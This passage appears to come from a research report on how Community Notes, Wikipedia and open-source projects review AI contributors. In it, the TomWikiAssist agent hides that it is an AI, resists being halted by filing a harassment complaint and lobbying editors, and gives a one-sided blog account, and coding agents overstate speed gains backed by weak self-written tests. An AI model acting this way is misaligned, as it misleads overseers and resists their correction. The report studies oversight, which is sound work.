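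*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a much larger analysis published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found a bigger lead for AI writers. It covered 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. Raters found 18.0% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. Among notes rated either helpful or unhelpful, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were helpful. There was one helpful AI note for every 304 ratings of AI notes, compared with one helpful human note for every 908 ratings of human notes.

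Much of that lead probably comes from the choice of posts. In Li and Bakker's study, where people and the AI writer covered the same flagged posts, the human notes succeeded 18.02% of the time, about twice the human average in Purnell's data. A note on a post that many users have already reported is more likely to succeed, whoever writes it. In Purnell's data, people also wrote many notes defending posts as not misleading, while the AI accounts only wrote notes calling posts misleading. Approval rates also varied widely among the AI accounts. Among notes with a verdict, the seven most productive accounts all had approval rates above 86%, but two small accounts had rates of only 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human figure.

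In Li and Bakker's data, the reasons raters gave were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative, than human ones. The AI writer cited Reuters and the BBC several times as often as people did, while people were more than four times as likely to cite posts on X. But raters did not find the AI notes more accurate. In Purnell's data, people who rejected a note called it incorrect about as often for AI notes (31.9%) as for human ones (31.6%), and Li and Bakker found no significant difference either.

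Raters were more likely to find AI notes unnecessary. Half of the unhelpful ratings for AI notes in Purnell's study gave this reason. One note correctly traced the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on ratings that gave this reason. Such notes are honest by the definition used here, since they invent nothing, but they use up attention that the community needs for finding real errors.

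### Drafts that people help to revise

Collaborative Notes are AI drafts on X that raters help to revise, so people can criticise a note while there is still time to change it. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok, X's own AI model, writes a draft. X later tells contributors whether Grok has accepted their suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes, which covered 10,600 posts and drew 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

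About 40% of the suggestions challenged a factual claim, 21% disputed whether the post needed a note at all, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly 5% objected to AI taking part in Community Notes, and Grok acted on 4% of those objections. It was far more likely to act on suggestions to change its sources, and it acted on 31.3% of editorial suggestions.

The final and best versions of the revised notes were rated significantly higher than the first drafts, and notes with more versions improved more. The best version's score is weak evidence of improvement, since the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the first even if the notes are no better. The final version is a fairer test, though De and colleagues had no comparison group in which Grok rewrote its drafts without human advice.

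They also looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Scores rose most after challenges to a claim, advice on Community Notes policy, and editorial changes, by a little over 0.08 in each case. Criticism of sources, the kind of suggestion Grok adopted most readily, had no clear effect on the score. Such criticism may still be useful, because a better source can make a note more accurate without making it more popular, which would hardly change the score.

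Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main reason seems to be that too few people rated them. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human notes. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with five ratings would reach helpful status only if they exceeded the model's predictions by an average of about 1.1, on a scale where the highest rating is 1. Most collaborative notes therefore had almost no chance of reaching helpful status, however good the text was.

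Each revision makes this worse because X treats the new version as a new note, and most people who rated the old version don't rate the new one. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. The posts themselves may also have contributed to the low success rate. Of these posts, 76.5% had no other note from a person or an AI writer, perhaps because they were harder to check or less visible. The raters who did take part were mostly veterans with stronger political leanings than other raters, and suggestions from the most partisan raters were associated with smaller improvements.

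### Approval and accuracy

All of these results measure what raters think of a note, and raters can approve of a false note or reject a true one. The evidence on how often they do is mixed.

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated check to test whether health notes cited evidence relevant to the post, represented that evidence faithfully, and helped the reader. Of the human-written notes that raters had approved, 73.19% passed all three tests. The researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That would be a serious weakness with AI writers, because they produce fluent text so easily. But AI models judged the notes, and a note could fail for being unhelpful, so the other 27% were not necessarily all false. In a 2024 study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, published before AI writers joined the system, medical professionals checked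 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate.

*Fact-check?* (2026) compares notes with Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts that users had asked it to check, which gives a rough test of whether raters can tell justified notes from unjustified ones. Among posts with at least one note calling them misleading, such a note was displayed on 27.5% of those Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. Raters seem to make the distinction, though not sharply. Some of the notes on "true" posts were probably fair, since more than a third of those displayed dealt with framing, context or side details, and Grok's verdicts may also be wrong.

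Raters also leave difficult cases alone. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 survey participants how hard it would be to check the claims in 2,250 posts about vaccines. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was to carry a helpful note. They believe raters avoid the effort, so plausible falsehoods get less correction than absurd ones. An AI writer that learns from ratings could pick up the same habit, because even a correct note on a hard case is probably less likely to be rated helpful.

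### The Community Writer

The Community Notes team at SpaceXAI runs the largest AI writer, called the Community Writer. It learns from ratings at nearly every stage. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using 22% of the ratings.

Before the AI writer drafts a note, a model predicts whether the post will ever carry a helpful one. This model discards 83% of the posts in the largest stream that X offers to AI writers. The full stream contains 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes, and the filter lowers that share to 55.8%. Two versions of Grok, one of them the model trained on past notes and ratings, then research a remaining post and write up to three drafts each. Another model, trained on the same kind of data, predicts whether raters will approve of a draft and blocks it if approval seems unlikely. Unlike these predictions, the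 screenshot check described earlier looks at the evidence itself.

Deleting notes early when they are likely to fail saves volunteers from having to reject them. It also helps the writer's record, because a deleted note still counts in the total but never receives an unhelpful verdict, which would have been subtracted from the hit rate. In the earlier example, a writer that deleted its ten failing notes in time would keep a limit of 50 a day, while a slower one would fall to 15. The rule therefore rewards writers for deleting notes quickly, which is desirable when a note is wrong, but the community can also lose a correct note because it was unpopular with the first few raters, before anyone else has looked at it.

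This is the clearest case so far of a community correcting the contributor as well as the record. Raters' judgments change which posts the Community Writer attempts and how it writes, and no one has to persuade a reluctant operator to act. But these corrections push it towards writing notes that raters approve, so Hullman's warning about rewarding visible signs of quality applies. Miller and colleagues measure success by whether notes earn helpful status, how many views they get and how few ratings they need, but don't independently check accuracy. They could have experts check a random sample of displayed human and AI notes every month, without telling the experts who wrote each one.

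Training on ratings exposes the AI writer to manipulation too. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which coordinated bad raters kept helpful notes on their chosen targets from being published. If the same ratings were later used as training data, the AI writer might learn to avoid those targets altogether.

The team that designed the entry test, the quotas and the scoring also runs the Community Writer, the most successful AI writer. To keep the process fair, the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as other AI writers, and anyone can read its code. These safeguards address favouritism better than shared errors. Grok writes the Community Writer's notes and the collaborative drafts, and Li and Bakker's independent system also used a Grok model to gather its evidence. If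 Grok misreads a certain kind of source, several apparently separate writers may repeat the mistake.

### Fewer authors for more of the notes

AI writers went from a novelty to the main source of visible notes in about eight months. In November 2025, CJR counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, the Community Writer alone wrote more than half of visible notes.

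Longino wanted critics with varied assumptions. Human raters still bring these, but the notes they choose among increasingly come from a few AI designs. Raters can reject a bad note, but they can't choose a correction that nobody has proposed. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal, so human authors still write notes on posts that AI writers don't cover. People did best on fast-moving topics and on those that call for nuanced knowledge.

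It is hard to tell whether AI writers are driving human writers away. Purnell saw no sign of it up to March 2026, with people writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues find that the community is weakening, but the decline started before the AI writers arrived. Of the people who joined as writers in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who joined a year after them. The share of notes reaching helpful status has been falling since May 2024.

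One worry was that people would give up if AI notes crowded theirs out. In 2025 Indicator reported an early estimate from the same researchers that having a first note published made people 5% more likely to write another. Their revised analysis compares first-time authors whose notes fell just above and just below the publication threshold. It puts the effect at 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so there may be no effect. When a fault briefly hid all notes from the public in May 2025, contributions fell to 57% of their usual level, which suggests that many people kept writing without an audience.

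Miller and colleagues regard AI notes as an addition to human work. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% have only AI notes, and they infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if AI notes were displacing human ones. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

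The totals suggest that some displacement has happened. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, the other writers, some of them also AI systems, were producing about 11% fewer helpful notes than people had a year earlier. The drop could reflect the older decline, competition from AI notes, or both. X could find out by keeping AI writers away from a random sample of flagged posts for a few weeks and counting the notes that people write there.

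## How does Wikipedia govern contributors that are not human?

Wikipedia has had automated contributors since 2002. Volunteers agree beforehand on what a program may do, and a named person is responsible for it. X, by contrast, admits an AI writer once it passes an automated exam, then limits its notes based on their ratings. Wikipedia's approach worked well for simple programs but has worked less well for language models, and in March 2026 the editors of English Wikipedia banned most text that these models write.

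### Bots and their operators

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits by itself, usually doing one repetitive job such as correcting common misspellings or repairing dead links. Some bots also write articles. In 2002, rambot began turning US census data into short articles about towns, and by 2013 Lsjbot had produced a million brief articles across several language editions.

Anyone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia must first apply to the volunteers of the Bot Approvals Group. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, both the request and the bot's user page should describe the task, whether a person assists, and how often and how fast the bot will run. The group usually asks for a short trial so that editors can inspect real edits before it decides. The account should also show clearly who operates it, according to Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms.

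If the bot makes mistakes, its operator has to fix the program and repair the damage. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block the account in the meantime, and many bots have a page where other editors can switch them off. A complaint therefore reaches someone who can change the program, whereas raters on X can't count on their complaints doing so.

Approval works partly because each bot's job is narrow. If a bot with permission to repair links starts rewriting biographies, anyone can see that it has exceeded its task without judging the quality of the biographies. An agent built on a language model can attempt almost any kind of edit, so a task description and fifty sample edits are much weaker evidence of what it will do next.

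### ClueBot NG and the price of a false alarm

ClueBot NG, which began work in 2010, checks people's edits for vandalism. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, statistical classifiers weigh the words and two-word phrases in an edit, including words that suggest vandalism is less likely. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then combines these scores with other information. If the final score is high enough, the bot reverts the edit, restoring the page's previous version.

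The operators of ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism, choose how many good edits it may wrongly revert, and the share of vandalism it catches depends on that choice. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of the developers gave the false-positive rate as 0.25%. Editors generally accepted that rate in return for removing over half of all vandalism.

At that rate, the share of the bot's reverts that are mistakes depends on how common vandalism is. If 500 of every 10,000 edits are vandalism, the bot catches at least 250 of them and wrongly reverts about 24 of the 9,500 good edits, so roughly one revert in eleven is a mistake. If only 100 are vandalism, the bot at the same setting catches about 50 and wrongly reverts about 25 good edits, so a third of its reverts are mistakes.

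During the trial, an editor complained that the bot had reverted edits made in good faith. The developer replied that most of its false positives were poor edits that looked like vandalism, and predicted that the stranger mistakes would virtually disappear as the bot learned from more examples. An editor could undo a bad revert at once, and the operators could use the mistake to train the bot, but a newcomer who did not know this might have left.

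Bots also revert one another. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues found that over Wikipedia's first ten years, on average, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while each person reverted other people about three times. They interpreted many of the bots' reverts as conflict, and newspapers wrote that bots had been at war for years.

Later in 2017, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis, looked at what the bots had been doing, and found that the overwhelming majority of the reverts were routine maintenance. When editors rename an article, for example, a bot updates the old links that lead to it, and if the editors change the name back, another bot changes the links back too. The second bot's edit counts as a revert, although neither bot made a mistake and their operators did not disagree. Counting reverts is therefore a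 poor way to measure how often a community corrects its members' work, unless someone also reads the edits.

### Why a plausible paragraph is expensive to check

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so a volunteer who sees an insult in a biography can remove it with a click or two. Because such edits are visibly bad, a program that mostly analyzes words can also catch many of them.

A neat paragraph with six citations takes far longer to check. A volunteer must open six sources, some behind paywalls or only in print, find the relevant passages and compare them with the text. At ten minutes a source, checking takes an hour, while a chatbot can write the paragraph in under a minute. If the citations are sound, the page doesn't change, so the next volunteer can't tell that anyone has checked it.

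Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organisation used paid staff to check Wikipedia articles for AI-written text. Wiki Education runs courses in which students and others write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. In 2025 its staff ran all 3,078 new articles from its programs since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 articles, none of them from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing those articles.

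Only 7% of the flagged articles had the invented sources they expected to find. In more than two-thirds, a believable sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. Nearly every cited sentence in most of the flagged articles had this fault, which Topaz and colleagues did not test for. By the standard of honesty used here, it is still a kind of invented evidence, since the sentence cites a source for information that the source does not contain.

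Wiki Education reports no similar check of the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. People also cite sources carelessly, so these figures do not show how much worse the AI text was than human text. They are better evidence of how well Wikipedia's ordinary checking worked. Anyone could have compared the articles with their sources, and some had probably been public for about two years. Staff nominated the worst articles for deletion under a procedure that any editor can halt, and other editors halted several of the nominations.

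In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking its participants' edits almost as they made them. The system sent an automatic email to anyone whose text Pangram flagged, often for an early exercise that would never become an article. Of 1,406 alerts, only 314 concerned live articles. Some participants removed their own text when they got the email, and staff, instructors or other Wikipedians removed the rest.

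About 5% of the 6,357 new editors that autumn added flagged text to live articles, compared with the 25% that staff had expected from the earlier trend. There was no comparison group without warnings, and some participants may have learned to disguise AI text instead of avoiding it. Pangram also donated its service. Researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through the detector, and it labelled all of them human. This is good evidence that the detector rarely flags human writing as AI, but not that it catches most AI text.

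Wiki Education was correcting contributors here, but the contributors were people, not the chatbots they had used.

AI systems can also reduce the work of checking articles. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a test by the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer, who asked GPT-5 to look for errors in the featured article on Wikipedia's front page each day. In a month it suggested 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. He still had to investigate all 56, but investigating a specific objection takes less reading than checking a whole article.

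Editors have made it easier to remove the most obvious AI text. Since August 2025, an administrator may delete a new page without discussion if it contains certain signs that no person reviewed it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that plainly do not exist. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who argued that the community had to be able to delete bogus text as quickly as people could generate it. But this procedure would probably miss most of the articles that Wiki Education found, because their sources were real.

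### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and creating new ones on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight. It did not at first disclose that it was an AI agent. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the Long Bets article a competent summary, good enough to pass a casual look. The volunteers who patrol new pages recognised the style and raised the matter on 6 March.

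When asked, the account admitted that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and running through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act by itself online. It added a notice to its user page that read in part, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing". ForkLog reports that an administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it for breaking the rule against unapproved bots.

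A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on that page what the agent's purpose had been. It answered at length and named a person as its operator, though nobody in that exchange had asked for the name. After an editor tried to halt it, the agent wrote a formal complaint about that editor's conduct. It objected to being called a "clanker", a slur for robots, described the attempt to halt it as harassment, and treated questions about its operator as a personal attack on him. The block prevented it from filing the complaint in the proper place, so it asked uninvolved editors to file it. Administrators then also removed its access to the discussion page.

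The agent then wrote about the block on a blog, where it accepted the decision as fair but portrayed the editors as hostile and left out its own complaint. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it wrote of its articles, "I chose them." It also discussed the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The previous month, another agent had published an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code for the software library matplotlib.

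It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. According to Gizmodo, he called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about it. The first attempt to halt the agent worked, but a later one failed. The editor named in the complaint found evidence in the project's public code history that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

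Wikipedia's volunteers found the account within days, turned the Long Bets article into a link to another page, and blocked further edits. The Wikipedian judged that the agent had caused far more drama on its discussion page than damage to the encyclopedia. But the volunteers had no way to correct the agent itself, and the one change to its program that they could trace apparently made it harder to stop. A block applies only to an account, so the same operator or agent could open another. Editors also couldn't be sure at the time that the name the agent had given was real, so they didn't know whom to hold responsible.

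The case also exposed a gap in the old rules. Some editors argued that a rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents, but others pointed out that it applied to editing at high speed and volume. TomWikiAssist had edited at about a person's pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which they also blocked. It had been changing a range of articles, ignoring warnings and routing its connection through home internet addresses.

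Seven months later the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported unapproved edits by agents that it believes OpenAI ran. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) says that almost all the edits were tests and that none appeared on pages general readers see. Greig writes in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) that the Foundation objected to how much work it took to uncover the edits. The Foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

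### The rule of March 2026

English Wikipedia already had a short guideline on AI-written articles when TomWikiAssist arrived. Editors had adopted it on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Its older version barred editors only from using large language models to generate new articles from scratch, so someone could still use a chatbot to add ten paragraphs to an existing article.

A March 2026 revision of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. By 27 March, editors had narrowed the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits",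 the wording reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

Press accounts describe the vote differently. Quartz reports a count of 40 to 2 and dates the decision to 20 March, while *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The guideline doesn't include a tally. Wikipedia makes such decisions by consensus, so arguments are supposed to count for more than the number of votes, but about 40 people is a small group to decide for an encyclopedia with millions of articles.

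Under the new rule, editors judge text by where it came from instead of whether it is accurate. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because a volunteer who can establish that a chatbot wrote a paragraph may remove it without opening any of its sources, though it can seem unfair to an editor who checks every sentence a model writes. Wikipedia's essay on large language models appeals to an informal social contract, under which editors put enough effort into their work that others don't have to clean up after them. Editors break that contract when they spend less time on the AI text they paste than others must spend checking it.

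Enforcement still depends on recognising AI text. According to the guideline, some people naturally write like a language model, so editors need more than stylistic signs before they punish anyone. They should also look at whether the text meets Wikipedia's other standards, which can mean checking a disputed paragraph against its sources.

The rule also gives operators less reason to disclose that they use AI. TomWikiAssist lost its editing rights soon after disclosing that it was an AI agent, while an agent that denies being one may keep its rights until someone finds proof. On X, a labelled AI writer can earn the right to publish more, which gives its operator a reason to use the label. Wikipedia still approves bots for other tasks, but it offers no comparable reward to operators who disclose that an agent writes their articles.

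The June copy of the guideline still included the ban. That month Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Since then, changes have mostly concerned detection. On 16 September, editors added an automatic filter for citations that may have come from a chatbot, and on 24 September English Wikipedia began warning people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. The warning may stop a newcomer who did not know the rule, but someone who retypes the text will not see it.

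### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without editors

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The company's AI model, Grok, which also writes notes on X, wrote some of the articles from scratch and adapted others from Wikipedia. The site opened with more than 800,000 articles and had over 5.6 million by early 2026.

Readers cannot edit articles on Grokipedia. Logged-in readers can report an error or suggest a change through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept it. Grok also proposes and approves its own changes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that Grok's proposals overtook those from people in December 2025 and made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok therefore judges reports of errors caused by its own misunderstandings, and a reader who disagrees with its decision has no other editor to persuade.

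Reviewers have found the same fault in Grokipedia that Wiki Education found in AI text on Wikipedia. In November 2025, the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added a line saying that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. PolitiFact also found citations to sources that did not exist. Researchers at Cornell University counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, though such sources made up a small share of the total. In a comparison of heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, the Grokipedia versions were much longer and had fewer references for their length.

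Some assessments of Grokipedia are more favourable. Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson, who study online information, found many thorough and well-organised articles. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, thought it sometimes supplied context and balance that Wikipedia lacked. He also found that one of its two entries on him had merged his career with a baseball coach's.

The two sites differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what a community of editors adds. Musk set out to remove what he saw as Wikipedia's left-wing bias. An analysis published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 found that, where the two encyclopedias diverge, Grokipedia cites more right-leaning news media. That could reflect Musk's aims as easily as the lack of human editors. Many of Grokipedia's articles closely resemble Wikipedia's, so Wikipedia's volunteers deserve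 part of the credit for whatever is accurate in them. Reviewers also tended to pick controversial subjects or their own biographies, where they were likely to find mistakes, so their findings can't be used to estimate either site's error rate.

The comparison is fairer when limited to who can correct an error, because that does not depend on Grok's politics or how well it writes. Around 22 March 2026, Grokipedia stopped carrying out readers' requests, and about a month later it stopped reviewing them. Grok's own edits stopped too. DiResta and Robertson reported in August that the company had not told anyone. Updates resumed in September, but for roughly six months readers who found a false statement could not get it changed. A false statement on Wikipedia may also last for months if nobody checks it, but the first reader who does can usually remove it that day.

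## Does code review keep AI contributors in check?

A Wikipedia edit normally appears at once, and other editors undo it if they object. Open-source software projects usually check a change before it takes effect, because one faulty line can break every program that relies on the project's code. Anyone can read the proposed change, a person with authority has to accept it, and a computer can do part of the checking.

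### From proposal to merge

Most of the projects discussed here keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores every past version. A contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to change the project's own version. The project's tests then run automatically to check whether the code still gives the expected results. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes, reads the altered lines and can ask for revisions, approve the pull request or close it. Merging adds the change to the project. If the change causes problems later, a maintainer can revert it, but people who have installed the faulty version keep it until they update.

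*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one pull request through these steps. Devin, a coding agent (an AI that writes and submits software changes), rewrote a slow function in the scheduling program Cal.com. It reported cutting the running time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test that fails if the function takes longer than two seconds. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened the pull request. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The test would catch a return to the old code, but the function could be ten times slower than Devin claimed and still pass.

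A test detects only the faults its author thought to look for, so an agent that writes both a change and its tests may overlook the same thing in each. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention, on inputs the agents' tests never tried. One change to a program that limits how often each user can connect let a blocked user back in when more than 1,024 users were active. The researchers chose changes that were practical to re-run and didn't re-run any written by humans, so these figures don't show how agents compare with people.

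Tests also can't show whether a change is worth making. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, once cut a program's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some of the work. The maintainer rejected the change because every session needed that work anyway, so users would save no time. In another project, a reviewer asked Copilot how much its change would save in real use, and it conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". Reviewers can therefore get an agent to withdraw a false claim by questioning it, but they asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected performance changes that Qi and colleagues read.

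### What projects allow

Many projects have begun to write policies for contributors who use AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. The search found no policy for about seven in eight of the 2,000, so these percentages describe only projects that have taken a position.

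Projects that permit AI contributions usually set conditions. In 67.3% of the policies, a person must be closely involved, for example by reviewing the change, testing it and being able to explain it. Contributors must disclose AI use under 48.8% of the policies, and 43.4% make the human contributor responsible for the whole submission. None of the policies excuses the contributor from responsibility. A critic can therefore put an objection to a person who is supposed to understand the code and can change how they use the AI system. About twice as many policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion (27.8%) as permit them.

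Projects have no common form for disclosing AI use. RustPython asks contributors which tool they used and how much of the work it did. The Linux kernel project stopped requiring the model's name to avoid giving software companies free advertising, and the Requests project tells contributors to remove any tag that credits an AI system as co-author. As a result, nobody can reliably follow one system's record from project to project. Unlike Wikipedia's ban, the policy of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, gives contributors a reason to disclose AI use. It promises no penalty for using AI but warns that maintainers will reject work if they suspect undisclosed use.

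The most common measures against poor AI-written work are closing pull requests with little or no review, banning users, and barring agents that operate without supervision. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who submit bad AI-written code, and other projects may use the list too. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes instructions for unsupervised agents to stop and to change their memory or settings so that they leave the project alone in future. These instructions are meant to correct the contributor without going through the operator, but they depend on the agent reading the file and obeying it. Hora and colleagues studied what the policies require and did not measure how often people or agents comply.

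Maintainers are still revising these rules. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy and found that maintainers had already revised 51% of them, although 84 of the files were created in 2026. Maintainers gave no clear reason for most revisions, but they explained 31, most often as efforts to tighten quality control or clarify disclosure. One project began to require proof that AI-assisted changes worked. NetBox, a program for managing computer networks, loosened its rules by replacing a ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents. An earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% allowed AI. The rise to 83.3% in the later study is weak evidence that projects are relaxing their rules, since that study covered more projects and sorted the policies differently.

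### What happened to the agents' changes

Research on outcomes relies heavily on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The studies below cover December 2024 to October 2025, so they describe agents at least a year older than today's. None assigned work to agents and people at random, so the differences they report could come from the kind of task, the project or the operator as well as from the quality of the code.

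In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people. For each merged pull request, he checked the next 90 days of edits to the file it had altered most for signs of a revert.

| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
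| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Codex may have written better code, or its operators may have given it easier jobs. The measure also misses faulty changes that someone rewrote instead of reverting, and it may count the reversal of a different change to the same file. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, so a low rate can mean sound code or inattentive users.

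Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written into the program. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times longer than the others. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. Kraishan did not confirm that attackers could exploit any of the patterns he found.

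These results are little help in judging what review contributed, because they mostly concern code that had already passed or bypassed it. Qi and colleagues studied review decisions in five projects from January to June 2025, comparing 1,059 pull requests from agents, nearly all of them Devin's, with 953 from people. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. The projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones.

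The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's, a far wider gap than the one in approval, because many people skipped the approval step. Of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% were merged anyway, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of people's. Code review therefore held Devin to a rule that human colleagues could often ignore, mainly because Devin could not merge its own work.

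Reviewing AI contributions more strictly does not always lead to better decisions. In crewAI, one of the five projects, Devin proposed deleting two lines of code that it said duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved that version within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The correct repair was delayed by a month, apparently because it first came from Devin's account.

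Other agents face less scrutiny than Devin because they submit work through their operator's account. Operators themselves merged 81% to 95% of the merged performance changes from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, depending on the agent. Qi and colleagues counted 306 of these operator merges, of which 209 took less than an hour, and 97% of those 209 contain no human comment. A change merged this way is public, but before it takes effect it gets about as much outside checking as an answer in a private chat. In one case, the owner of an audio program took four minutes to merge a change that was supposed to store a calculation for reuse. The new code never stored it, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

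When maintainers do refuse a change, they often don't explain why. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 rejected pull requests and found no explanation in 67.9% of them. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so human contributors often get no explanation either, and some contributors had closed their own pull requests. But an operator who gets no reason can't tell whether the code was wrong, the project didn't want the feature, or nobody had time to look. A community that gives no criticism will struggle to meet Longino's condition that criticism should lead to change.

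AI tools can comment on far more code than volunteers can, but their comments may not help get a change merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% (127 of 281) of those with comments only from AI tools, compared with 68.4% (804 of 1,176) of those with comments only from people. Merge rates for pull requests with both kinds of reviewer mostly fell in between.

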